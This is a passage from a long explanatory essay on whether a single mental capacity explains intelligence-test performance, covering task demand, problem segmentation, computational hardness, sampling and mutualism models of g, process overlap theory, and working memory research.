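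Managing more goals looks like having more capacity, but the ability to find an abstract rule could just as well be knowledge or a way of looking at the problem. The test can't easily separate the two abilities, because the problems that use this rule come only at the end, where accuracy is lowest. Matching two total scores is also weak evidence, since quite different pairs of programs could have solved 23 and 32 problems. The simulations do show that a few specific abilities are enough to turn a median score into a top one.

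### Splitting the problem

BETTERAVEN took up the rules of a problem one at a time, and people may fail problems with many rules because they don't manage to work that way. In a recent paper on figural matrices, Weber, Jelen and colleagues note that test-takers must set aside one rule before applying the next, and that earlier studies consistently found moderate correlations between matrix test scores and task-switching ability.

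The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues at Cambridge tested the idea directly by changing the layout of matrix problems. Each problem was a two-by-two grid of three-part figures with one figure missing. In the combined version, people saw the whole figures and had to draw the missing one. In the separated version, each part had its own small grid, so the problem was already divided into three. Drawing the answer let people work on one part at a time without holding the others in mind. One experiment had no time limit, so slow thinkers were not at a disadvantage.

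Adults with low fluid intelligence still did poorly on the combined version. Their errors largely disappeared on the separated version (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022, *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*). *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2017) reports that scores on the modified test also correlated strongly with scores on the Cattell Culture Fair, a traditional test of fluid intelligence. The modified test therefore still measured much of what an ordinary intelligence test does, even with most of the load on memory and speed removed. Dividing the problem in advance removed most of what low scorers found hard, and a later summary from the Unit described the divided problems as "trivially easy".

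"Trivially easy" problems can't show whether low scorers caught up completely, because almost everyone solves them, which hides any remaining differences. O'Brien and colleagues gave both versions to 115 children aged six to ten and scored each part of the drawing separately. The children got 56% of the parts right on combined problems and 89% on separated ones. If mistakes on the three parts are independent, a child with these scores would get all three parts right on about 18% of the combined problems and 70% of the separated ones (0.56³ and 0.89³). But children with lower fluid intelligence gained no more than the others, and fluid intelligence predicted scores on the separated version almost as well as on the combined one, with correlations of about 0.37 and 0.40. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that children of this age may all behave like adults with low fluid intelligence, who rarely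 divide the problem themselves. They also acknowledge that the two layouts may still differ in how much working memory they require.

The combined problems were still hard after the experimenters had shown every child how to divide two-part examples and work through them one part at a time. Children who did the separated version first did no better on the combined one afterwards. In most of their mistakes, children drew a shape that appeared in the grid but was wrong for that position, as a child might do after noticing the pieces without working through any one of them. In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding how deficits in sub- and higher- order cognitive processes*, O'Brien found that the ability to divide problems helped predict children's problem solving even after she accounted for working memory and processing speed.

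These results are hard to explain if a task's demand depends only on its most complex step. When the problem is split into three parts, each part relates only a few simple figures, and people who fail the combined version can do all three. On that account, the combined problem should demand no more than the separated one. Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, reported a similar result with a task in which people searched for targets using several independent rules. Participants applied only one rule at a time, yet adding rules made people with lower fluid intelligence perform worse. In related experiments, people often neglected a rule in a complicated set of instructions although they could still recite it.

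An advocate of the capacity model can reply that finding a way to divide the problem, and sticking to it, is itself demanding. Halford and colleagues' remark about planning the day-of-the-week puzzle supports this, because a person has to grasp some of the relations in a problem before they can tell how to divide it. If so, the combined problem does demand more than the separated one, and the layout of the page is part of the task. This reply lets the advocate keep the idea of demand but makes demand harder to measure, since nobody knows how many variables a person must relate to discover a good way of dividing a problem.

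### Problems that are hard for computers

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by the time and memory needed to solve it. *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, a review of work in this area, states the expectation that people can solve only problems whose requirements fall below their limits, which is very close to the capacity model. The economists Peter Bossaerts and Carsten Murawski, later with Juan Pablo Franco, have tested whether such measures predict whether people solve a problem.

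Their main example is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are these:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | £30 | £5.00 |
| B | 5 kg | £24 | £4.80 |
| C | 5 kg | £23 | £4.60 |

An obvious method is to take items in order of value per kilogram. This picks A, worth £30, after which nothing else fits. The best answer is B and C, worth £47, which a person can reach by putting B in first and then applying the obvious method to the rest. The problem therefore scores 1 on a measure called Sahni-k, the number of items a person must place correctly before the obvious method gives the best answer. In *Not so smart?*, an experiment on stimulant drugs with problems scoring from 0 to 4, participants solved about half of the problems and did worse as the score rose.

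Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) found in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* that people did worse on knapsack problems with higher computational complexity. Only a minority of participants found the best set of items, often quickly, and they appeared not to realise it was the best.

Sahni-k depends on one particular method, so it has the same weakness as Pascual-Leone's count. Another measure avoids this by asking a yes-or-no question. Can someone fit at least £46 worth of items into the knapsack above? Since the most anyone can fit is £47, the answer is yes, but only just. If the target were £30, almost any sensible attempt would succeed, and if it were £70, the target would be plainly out of reach. The measure is the distance between the target and the best possible value, divided by the total value of all the items:

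- target £30: (47 − 30) / 77 = 0.22
- target £46: (47 − 46) / 77 = 0.01
- target £70: (70 − 47) / 77 = 0.30

Low values mean hard problems, for computers as well as people, and the calculation makes no reference to how anyone goes about solving them.

*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) applied the measure to three kinds of problem. In addition to knapsack problems, participants judged whether a route of a given length could visit twenty cities, and whether some setting of five switches would turn on every bulb in a set. On average, they answered 83% to 87% of the problems correctly, and they did worse on all three kinds when the measure indicated a harder problem. The measure accounted for 74% of the differences in accuracy between route problems and 47% between knapsack problems, but only 17% between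 the logic puzzles with switches. All the solvable logic puzzles had a value of exactly zero, so the measure could do little to distinguish them.

This is the strongest evidence that someone can calculate part of a task's demand without looking at who passes it or assuming how they will do it. But each participant in Franco and colleagues' study solved only one kind of problem, so the study didn't test whether the same person would reach the same level on all three. In a later knapsack experiment, *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, participants' accuracy ranged from 48% (no better than guessing) to 95%, which no measure of the problems alone can explain. Problems with a target close to the limit may also be hard simply because a small slip in adding up weights changes the answer when the target is £1 from the limit but not when it is £17 away.

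### Difficulty and complexity

A task can be difficult without being complex, which means requiring a person to combine or transform a lot of information at once. For example, few people can repeat a list of forty words after hearing it once if the words are unrelated, because the list is long and no word is connected to the next.

Rote memory tests have lower *g* loadings than reasoning tests. Repeating digits in reverse order correlates more with *g* than repeating them in the order given, and the only difference is that the person has to rearrange the digits while remembering them. Memorizing a long list can therefore be as difficult as solving a matrix problem but measure *g* less well.

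In Franco and colleagues' logic puzzles, adding more bulbs gave people more to read and made them take longer, but it didn't significantly lower their accuracy. A measure of capacity demand should therefore track complexity rather than pass rates, which also reflect length, missing knowledge and unfamiliar layout.

### Whether demand belongs to the task alone

Halford and colleagues offer the best attempt at a demand that belongs to the task alone. They define it by the most complex step in "the least demanding strategy available to humans for that task". Written out, the rule is:

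demand of a task = the lowest value, across all methods, of the load of the method's heaviest step

Solving the wine puzzle takes six schemes with algebra and perhaps three with the argument about volumes, so its demand is three or lower. The rule gives each task one number, as the capacity model requires. But that number depends on which methods the researcher knows, and discovering a method that needs fewer schemes would lower the demand of a task that hadn't changed.

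The larger problem is that people taking a test may not find the least demanding method. Someone with a capacity of five would fail the wine puzzle using algebra but pass it by reasoning about volumes. Someone with a capacity of six would pass even using algebra, but with no capacity to spare. Halford and colleagues accept that different people use different strategies, that one person may use several, and that a measure of complexity has to be specific to the process the person actually uses. Duncan's experiments extend this point, because the people who failed had enough capacity for every part of the task but did not divide it into those parts.

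A task's demand therefore depends on the method used to do it. The task itself sets a minimum, which seems to be high and fairly fixed for problems such as five-way interactions, where every variable affects the answer and none can be removed. For problems that can be split into separate parts, including many in intelligence tests, the minimum is low, and most of the demand a person faces comes from the method they find. So the threshold rule should say that a person can complete a task only if their capacity reaches the demand of some method they know or can discover. Comparing a person's capacity with the task's minimum can rule out success, but predicting success also requires some knowledge of which methods are available to them.

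## What the general factor shows about its cause

The main evidence that people have a single general mental capacity is the positive manifold, the tendency of people who score well on one mental test to score well on others. Scores would correlate this way if every test drew on one capacity. But the correlations don't show that such a capacity exists, because at least three models without one also produce them.

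### Why a general factor always appears

Whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, factor analysis will find a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. This follows from the algebra of tables of positive numbers, so finding *g* in a set of tests adds nothing to the finding that they correlate. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, for example, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) reduced a table of car measurements to two factors. The first was roughly the size of the car, which rose with weight, length, engine size and price, and fell with fuel economy. This factor is a useful summary of weight and length, but it can't be their cause.

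The general factor usually describes much of the variance, though the algebra doesn't guarantee this. Shalizi invented sets of five tests and picked the correlations between them at random from 0 to 1, discarding impossible combinations. Across a thousand tries, one factor described 47% of the variance on average. For real intelligence tests he puts the usual figure at around a third, while the psychologists Kovacs and Conway (2016) cite estimates of 40% and 50% in *Process Overlap Theory*. Correlations with no common cause can therefore produce a figure of this size.

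Shalizi also suspects that the correlations are partly a product of test design, because psychologists tend to accept a new test only if it correlates with the old ones. A reply to him, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, lists test makers who tried to avoid *g* and failed. The revised Woodcock-Johnson battery of 1989 was meant to measure nine separate abilities, but the correlations among its 29 tests are all positive, from 0.05 to 0.73. When John Carroll reanalysed the data, most of the tests loaded most highly on *g*. In another study, people took 42 tests from three batteries with different makers, and all 861 correlations were positive. Jean Piaget devised tasks to study the stages of childhood and had no interest in differences between children. Yet in a sample of 150 children, 27 of these tasks had a strong general factor, and the total score on them correlated highly with an IQ score. That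 sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which inflates the correlations.

These cases refute the charge that the correlations exist only because test makers wanted them, so the correlations need another explanation. Kovacs and Conway also reject the charge, though they don't believe in a general capacity.

### Thousands of independent abilities

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In his account, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

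Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 11 tests, the number in a widely used IQ battery. Each test used between 1 and 500 abilities from a shared pool of 500, with both the number and the abilities chosen at random. Each test also used a random number of abilities that no other test used, which brought the total across all tests to 2,766 abilities. He assigned each of 1,000 simulated people a random level of every ability, independently of the others, and added up the levels relevant to each test, plus a little random error, to get their scores.

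A single factor described 48% of the variance in these scores. Every test had a loading of at least 0.42, and the highest was 0.96. A standard statistical check gave no sign that the data needed more than one factor. When Shalizi repeated the procedure a thousand times with new random numbers, the factor described only 29% of the variance on average.

A short calculation explains why random overlap looks like a single cause. Suppose one test uses *n*₁ abilities from the pool and *t*₁ abilities altogether, and another uses *n*₂ and *t*₂. On average they will share *n*₁*n*₂/500 abilities. Their correlation is the number they share divided by √(*t*₁*t*₂). This can be rearranged as a product with one part for each test:

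correlation = [*n*₁ / √(500*t*₁)] × [*n*₂ / √(500*t*₂)]

Spearman took this pattern, in which every correlation is the product of two loadings, as the sign of a single general factor. In the simulation, test 1 used 478 pool abilities out of 506 in total, and test 2 used 326 out of 388. They should share about 312 abilities and correlate at 312/443, or 0.70. The formula also gives loadings close to those that Shalizi's software found:

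| Test | Abilities from the pool | All abilities | Loading by the formula | Loading in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 478 | 506 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 326 | 388 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 229 | 702 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 278 | 751 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

In this imaginary population, *g* is approximately a person's total across the 500 pool abilities. That total doesn't act as a limit, because a person with a high total can be weak in the abilities a task uses and do worse on it than someone with a lower total. An advocate of the capacity model could still call the total a capacity, as some researchers who have revived Thomson's model do.

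*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* treats the difference between the two models as unimportant for most purposes. Height is the sum of many bone lengths, yet it is a real dimension on which people differ. Similarly, *g* could be a sum of many abilities and still predict school results and job performance. This is a fair defence of IQ as a predictor, but it doesn't support the threshold rule, under which the total itself determines whether a person can do a task.

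### Objections to sampling

Shalizi did not offer the simulation as a serious account of the mind, and he says its biggest fault is that its general factor is too strong. The simulated tests easily pass the check for a single factor, which real IQ batteries all fail. Real tests form clusters, which Spearman called group factors. Randomly sampling abilities from one pool produces no clusters, so a realistic version would need rules for which abilities each test draws on.

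The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections. On Thomson's model, a test that uses few abilities can't have a high loading on *g*. By the formula, even a test with no abilities of its own would need 320 of the 500 pool abilities to reach a loading of 0.8. Raven's matrices have one of the highest loadings of any test, though they consist of simple shapes and need little knowledge. Jensen found it odd that they correlate so well with vocabulary, which seems to draw on quite different abilities. He also pointed out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must have much in common, yet these two tests correlate less with each other than vocabulary does with arranging blocks to match a pattern.

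Whether the Raven result counts against sampling depends on what makes a test narrow. Unlike Jensen, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, think that solving a matrix problem takes many abilities at once, and that sampling is the most obvious explanation of the test's high loading. They also doubt that the facts behind Jensen's and Eysenck's objections are robust. Jensen had anticipated part of this answer and called it circular, because a sampling theorist can always say that any two highly correlated tests must share many abilities. His objection has force until someone can count the abilities a test uses without looking at its correlations.

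Jensen's last objection is that brain injuries sometimes destroy one ability and leave closely correlated ones intact. If two abilities correlated because they share parts, damage that ruins one should also harm the other. In his reply, quoted in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, Jensen prefers to compare the abilities to two electric motors that run off one battery. As the battery weakens, both motors slow down, but breaking one motor does not affect the other.

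Kovacs and Conway use the same kind of injury to argue against *g*. They say that if people used one general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, brain damage could not impair one and leave the other intact. Both arguments are sound against their targets, because specific injuries are evidence against a general capacity that works like a shared component and against abilities made of a large common stock of parts. Such injuries are not evidence against a quality that the whole brain has to some degree, such as the speed or efficiency of its cells. An advocate of the capacity model who accepts Jensen's picture should therefore think of capacity as something like a battery's voltage rather than a central processor that all tasks use.

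Genetic evidence also raises a difficulty for Thomson's model. Shalizi shows that if each of Thomson's abilities were heritable, the general factor would look heritable too, so heritability can't decide between the models. But he doesn't discuss what the same assumption implies about genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genetic differences affect two test scores. If different genes affect each ability, two tests share genetic influences only as far as they share abilities, so their genetic correlation should roughly equal their ordinary correlation, which is 0.70 for tests 1 and 2. The behavioural geneticists Robert Plomin and Frank Spinath, quoted in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, report genetic correlations close to 1 between specific abilities. So real abilities seem to share many more of their genetic causes than Thomson's independent ones would. One gene might affect many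 abilities, or many genes might affect some property of the whole brain, and the second possibility is close to Jensen's battery.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed that abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help one another develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, for example, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. They called this mutualism and borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence. Van der Maas and colleagues restate the equation for the growth of ability *i*:

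rate of growth of *x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Genes and environment together determine *K*ᵢ. The first term makes the ability grow along an S-shaped curve and level off at *K*ᵢ. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i* grow.

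Growth stops when the two terms cancel, and the equation then simplifies to:

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a share of the final level of every other ability. If there are two abilities and that share is 0.3, a person with limits of 10 and 6 will reach levels of 13.0 and 9.9, and a person with limits of 10 and 12 will reach 14.9 and 16.5. Both people have the same limit on the first ability, but the second person does better at it because their other ability helped it more. If the two limits are unrelated and equally variable across a population, the final levels will correlate at 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.55.

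With many abilities, much weaker help is enough. Two abilities that help each other with a strength of only 0.05 will correlate at 0.10. Sixteen abilities that all help one another this weakly will correlate at 0.51, because each ability also helps the others indirectly. Tests of these abilities would have the same correlations as tests that all have a loading of 0.71 on a single general factor. Van der Maas and colleagues note that the mutual-help model and the general-factor model imply the same table of correlations when all the abilities help one another equally, so no analysis of the table could tell the models apart.

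Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is about as strong at age three as it is later, whereas mutualism should make correlations grow during childhood. Van der Maas and colleagues say that a published rebuttal showed his main premise to be wrong. Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning in one area helps much in distant ones. But the model needs only weak help: with sixteen abilities, a person whose limit in one ability is 10 points higher ends up only 1.9 points higher in each of the others, an effect that a study of a few dozen children could easily miss. The genetic correlations are a greater problem for mutualism. In its simplest version, with unrelated limits, the genetic correlation between two abilities would again equal the ordinary one, which is far from 1.

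Under mutualism, a person has many separate limits, which the capacity model doesn't allow. Unlike the capacity model, mutualism also predicts that raising one ability early in life will eventually raise others a little, with no change in any general quantity. Van der Maas and colleagues suspect that several explanations are true together. In their combined model, abilities strengthen one another, each test samples several abilities, and a few central abilities, probably including working memory, have stronger links to the rest.

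### Several requirements at once

In Thomson's model, abilities add up, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory drops this assumption for abilities of different kinds. It holds that a test item requires processes specific to one area, such as handling words or picturing shapes. The item also requires executive processes that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions, and replacing old information with new. Tests in every area use executive processes, but different tests use different ones, and no single process is used in all tests. The overlap in executive processes makes all tests correlate, and the overlap in verbal or spatial processes creates the clusters that Thomson's model lacks.

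The formula extends the item response models described earlier. For each kind of process, it adds up how far the person's abilities lie above or below the item's difficulty, and turns the sum *S* into a chance:

chance of meeting one requirement = e^*S* / (1 + e^*S*)

It then multiplies the chances for each kind of process the item requires. Suppose a person is one unit above the difficulty on one process and one unit below it on another. If both processes are verbal, *S* is 0 and the chance is 50%. If one is verbal and the other executive, the chances are 73% and 27%, and their product is 20%. The strength therefore makes up for the weakness only when both processes are of the same kind.

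Now take an item with verbal, spatial and executive requirements, and a person who has a 0.9 chance of meeting each of the first two and a 0.4 chance of meeting the third:

| Change | Calculation | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Verbal chance rises to 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Executive chance rises to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.73 |

Making verbal processing nearly perfect raises the person's chance of success only from 32.4% to 35.6%, while making the executive process as good as the others more than doubles it. The chance of success can never be higher than the lowest of the three processes' chances, so the person's weakest process matters most.

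A strict version of this theory would give each task several thresholds, and a person would have to clear all of them. Suppose one task needs a verbal level of 8, another needs a spatial level of 8, and both need an executive level of 5. Anna has a verbal level of 9 and a spatial level of 6, Ben has the reverse, and both have an executive level of 7. Anna can do only the first task and Ben only the second, so no single ranking of people by ability and tasks by difficulty can fit both results. If both tasks needed an executive level of 8, Anna and Ben would fail both, and the results would look as though a single capacity had determined them. The single-capacity model can therefore be a good approximation for tasks where most failures are executive, but a poor one for other tasks.

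John Duncan's experiments, in which people ignored rules they could still recite, produced something like an executive threshold. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters on one side. Near the end, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch from then on. Kovacs and Conway report that nearly everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 ignored the sign and almost nobody above 100 did. That change is much steeper than the rise over about 50 IQ points calculated earlier for a typical test item. Longer instructions made people ignore the sign more often, even when the extra rules were irrelevant to what they were doing at the time.

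Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) used the theory to generate realistic data in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. They simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes each: 50 verbal, 50 spatial, 50 for reasoning and 50 executive. Each item on nine tests used about 20 processes, of which about six were executive for verbal and spatial items and about 14 for reasoning items. The scores fitted the standard hierarchy, with verbal, spatial and reasoning factors below a general factor, and reasoning had the highest loading on *g*. The simulation therefore avoids the fault that Shalizi found in Thomson's model. But Conway and colleagues chose how many executive processes each kind of test would use, so the simulation shows only that the theory could be true.

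### Tests of process overlap

In the simulation, three executive processes each explained a different portion of the variance in *g*, about 16% apiece. If the theory is right, the same pattern should appear when executive processes are measured in real people. If a single capacity lies behind these measures, they should all explain the same portion.

Conway and colleagues looked for this pattern in three existing datasets, with 243, 234 and 945 participants. In each analysis, only one measure of executive processing explained variance in *g* that the others didn't. Conway and colleagues attribute their failure to find the pattern largely to problems with the methods of the earlier studies, such as tasks that don't isolate one process.

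*Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed data from 228 adults who had taken 18 short intelligence tests and three tasks that measured response speed. One task required them to ignore distracting arrows, another to stay alert for a rare letter, and the third to choose between one, two or four responses. Each task became harder in steps, so the researchers could separate the effect of the added demands from a person's basic speed. Performance on all three tasks was related to *g*, but none explained any part of *g* that the other two did not. What the three had in common accounted for about a quarter of the variance in *g*. Taking attention into account hardly changed the remaining links between particular pairs of abilities, although the theory implies that it should weaken them.

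*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021), a second reanalysis, used data from 237 young adults who had done four reasoning tests and twelve tasks that required them to suppress a habitual response, switch between two rules, or clear old information from memory. The researchers compared easy and hard versions of each task to try to isolate the executive part. General speed on the first two kinds of task correlated 0.36 with reasoning. The correlation was 0.22 for clearing information from memory, 0.16 for keeping two rules ready, and about zero for switching between them. The executive measures were unrelated to one another, as process overlap theory predicts, but they didn't explain reasoning well.

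Both results fit a single underlying quantity somewhat better than they fit several independent executive processes, but they are weak evidence. Both studies measured executive processes by response times, while the theory is about errors on difficult items. Frischkorn and von Bastian's reasoning tests had time limits, which may have exaggerated the role of speed, and their measure of how well people suppress responses was too unreliable to use. Troche and colleagues consider it premature to reject the theory because they tested only two aspects of attention.

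Frischkorn and von Bastian point out that process overlap theory can fit almost any correlation between executive tasks, because its defenders can always say that neither task isolated a single process and that the two share several. Defenders of the capacity model can similarly blame any missing correlation on a poor measure. Both theories will be hard to refute until researchers agree on how to measure one mental process by itself.

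### Weaker correlations at higher ability

Another way to compare the models is to ask whether *g* matters equally at all levels of ability. In 1927 Spearman reported that test scores correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among people of high ability, which he called the law of diminishing returns. Kovacs and Conway cite several later studies that found the same, and some that found weaker correlations in generations with higher average scores.

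Neither Spearman's equation nor Thomson's model predicts that tests will correlate more strongly in less able groups. Both add up contributions, so a point of *g*, or one more ability, adds the same amount to anyone's score. The effect does appear if a person's chance of success is the product of their chances of meeting each requirement of a task. Suppose two long tests share an executive requirement, and each also has a requirement of its own. Half the people have a 0.5 chance of meeting a test's own requirement and half have a 0.9 chance, independently for the two tests. In a group with weak executive processes, half the people have a 0.12 chance of meeting the shared requirement and half have a 0.50 chance. In a stronger group the two chances are 0.73 and 0.95, which is about the same gap in logits. Each person's expected score on a test is the product of their two chances. The tests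 correlate at 0.77 in the weaker group and at 0.17 in the stronger one, because most people in the stronger group meet the shared requirement and their scores depend mainly on what is specific to each test.

The weaker correlations at higher ability also fit a single capacity with a threshold. Once people have enough capacity for the items on a test, extra capacity doesn't raise their scores, and the remaining differences come from knowledge, practice and interest. The finding is therefore evidence for some kind of bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether that bottleneck is one process or several. To separate the two accounts, Kovacs and Conway propose comparing tests of working memory with tests that need only storage. If executive processes are the bottleneck, the correlation between verbal and spatial tests should weaken more at higher ability for working memory than for simple storage.

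How researchers select people can produce a similar pattern by accident. In Shalizi's first set of random data, two imaginary tests correlated at 0.24 among all 1,000 people but at only 0.02 among those who scored above 120 on one of them, because a group chosen for high scores varies less. The same happens when researchers study university students. In 1964 the psychologist J. P. Guilford reported that up to a quarter of the correlations among his intelligence tests were no different from zero, but *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* describes a later reanalysis in which they were all positive after the analyst corrected for the narrow range of ability and other distortions. A test that is too easy for able people has a similar effect, because their scores bunch near the top. A fair comparison needs high and low groups with equally wide ranges of ability, and tests hard enough to challenge both.

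## Working memory and mental speed as the limiting capacity

If a single quantity lies behind *g*, the two main candidates are working memory capacity and mental speed, meaning how fast a person carries out simple mental steps. Either would fit the capacity model. Someone who can hold only four things in mind at once cannot complete a task that requires holding five, and a slow thinker may fail a task if its parts fade from memory before they can be combined.

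### Measuring working memory

Working memory is usually measured with a complex span task, in which people remember things while doing something else. In one version, called computation span, a person sees an equation such as 8 / 4 = 3 for six seconds, decides whether it is correct, and memorises the number after the equals sign either way. After three to seven equations, the person recalls the numbers in order. The equations are meant to stop the person from silently repeating the numbers. A simple span task, such as repeating digits, has no second task.

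In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the most influential account of working memory. It has a "phonological loop" that holds the sounds of words and numbers, a "visuospatial sketchpad" that holds images and positions, and a "central executive" that directs attention between them. Complex span tasks demand more of the central executive than simple ones do. In 1999 the psychologist Randall Engle and his colleagues found that what several complex span tasks had in common correlated at 0.59 with fluid intelligence, and that simple memory tests added nothing to the prediction. Repeating digits backwards also has almost twice the *g* loading of repeating them forwards. So working memory's link with intelligence seems to come mainly from processing information rather than storing it.

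### How closely working memory and reasoning correlate

The strongest early evidence is *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity* (1990), in which Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal tested 2,144 US Air Force recruits in four groups. In one memory task, a computer briefly displayed three letters, such as H, N and C, followed by an instruction such as "add 4", for which the answer is L, R, G. Moving four places along the alphabet is easy, but a person has to remember the first answer while working out the second and third. The factor formed by the memory tasks correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with the factor formed by the reasoning tests.

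Some of that agreement may come from arithmetic. The reasoning tests included word problems about hours worked, and one of the memory tasks gave people statements such as A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8 and asked for A and B. People who are good at arithmetic would do well on both.

In 2005 two groups of researchers used the same studies to estimate the correlation between working memory and intelligence, and got very different results. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle combined 86 samples in *Working Memory and Intelligence* (2005) and found an average correlation of 0.48, which means that the two share 23% of their variance. Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues reanalysed the data and put the correlation at 0.85, or 72% of the variance. A third team, led by Michael Kane, used only the 14 data sets that measured fluid intelligence suitably and got 0.72, with individual results from 0.41 to 1.00.

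The two figures answer different questions. Ackerman and colleagues averaged the correlations between single memory tasks and single ability tests, after correcting for measurement error. That correction removes the effects of chance but leaves in whatever is peculiar to each test, such as skill with letters or with shapes. Oberauer and colleagues estimated the correlation between what all the memory tasks have in common and what all the ability tests have in common. The link between the two is a product:

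correlation between two tests = loading of the first × correlation between the factors × loading of the second

If each test has a loading of 0.75 on its own factor and the factors correlate at 0.85, two tests of different factors will correlate at 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.48. The same data can therefore show a correlation of 0.85 between the factors and 0.48 between single tests.

The same gap appears in *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 215 Chinese university students who took two memory tasks and two reasoning tests. The four correlations between a memory task and a reasoning test ranged from 0.19 to 0.24, with an average of 0.215. The two memory tasks correlated at 0.63 and the two reasoning tests at 0.30. Dividing 0.215 by √(0.63 × 0.30), as in Spearman's correction, gives a correlation of 0.49 between the memory and reasoning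 factors. The paper's own model gave 0.52.

The capacity model makes a claim about an underlying quantity, not any particular test, so the relevant correlation is the one between factors. But a factor also reflects everything else its tests share. If some people try harder than others on both sets of tests, or both sets reward quick work, the correlation rises without any shared capacity. Even the highest of these averages is below 1. Wang and colleagues fitted a model that treated memory and reasoning as one thing, and it matched their data badly. Ackerman's co-author Margaret Beier kept the original position in the title of a reply to both critiques, *Working Memory and Intelligence Different Constructs*.

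Time limits account for some of the disagreement. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes a review by the Polish psychologist Adam Chuderski of 26 studies that used Raven's matrices. Reasoning correlated more strongly with working memory when people had less time. He then tested 1,377 people aged 15 to 46. Working memory explained all of the variance in reasoning among those who had 20 minutes for the reasoning tests, but 38% among those who had an hour, a correlation of about 0.62. In a second study without time pressure, it explained about a third. Learning from earlier problems how to handle later ones also contributed to better reasoning, separately from working memory. So the claim that reasoning is little more than working memory holds when people have to hurry, but much less well when they have more time.

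Psychologists also disagree about which tasks measure working memory. In an n-back task, a person watches a sequence and reports whenever an item matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier, which requires keeping a list in mind and continually updating it. When Burgoyne (2025) analysed scores on n-back and complex span tasks, the two fell on separate factors, and each had almost no loading on the other's factor (between −0.02 and 0.03), although they appear to demand the same ability. Other researchers, who used a wider mixture of memory tasks, have reported a correlation between factors as high as 0.96. Conway, who helped to devise process overlap theory, notes that two researchers can share a definition of working memory but measure it differently, and so reach different views of how it relates to intelligence. This is awkward for the capacity model, because a single quantity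 should show up in any good measure of it.

### Whether harder problems depend more on capacity

Several teams have tested whether working memory limits performance on intelligence tests. They reasoned that if it does, scores on problems with more rules should correlate more strongly with working memory than scores on problems with one rule. All but one of these studies found no such increase, and most of the researchers took this as evidence that working memory is not the cause of differences in reasoning.

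Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands*, showed that the inference is wrong. They began with the threshold rule that a person solves a three-rule problem only if they have room in working memory for three rules. They considered this strict cut-off unrealistic because mental processes are noisy, so they replaced it with a steep curve from item response theory. They also let ability depend on something besides working memory, such as alertness or skill at discovering rules.

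The model has three versions. In the first, working memory is a continuous amount that adds to ability. In the second, it is a whole number of slots, each holding one rule, and a person sometimes loses a slot through inattention. In the third, it is a resource that people divide equally among a problem's rules. Someone with two units can give both to a one-rule problem but only half a unit to each rule of a four-rule problem. If half a unit gives an 80% chance of applying a rule correctly, the chance of solving the four-rule problem is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

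Frischkorn and Oberauer ran each version of their simulation 12,000 times on 17 imaginary Raven problems. Working memory was a cause of performance every time, but they could get almost any pattern of correlations between the two, including correlations that fell as problems needed more rules.

A small example with the strict rule shows why. Suppose that equal numbers of people have capacities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that nothing else affects success:

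| Rules in the problem | People who solve it | Correlation with capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none, because everyone passes |
| 2 | 80% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0% | none, because everyone fails |

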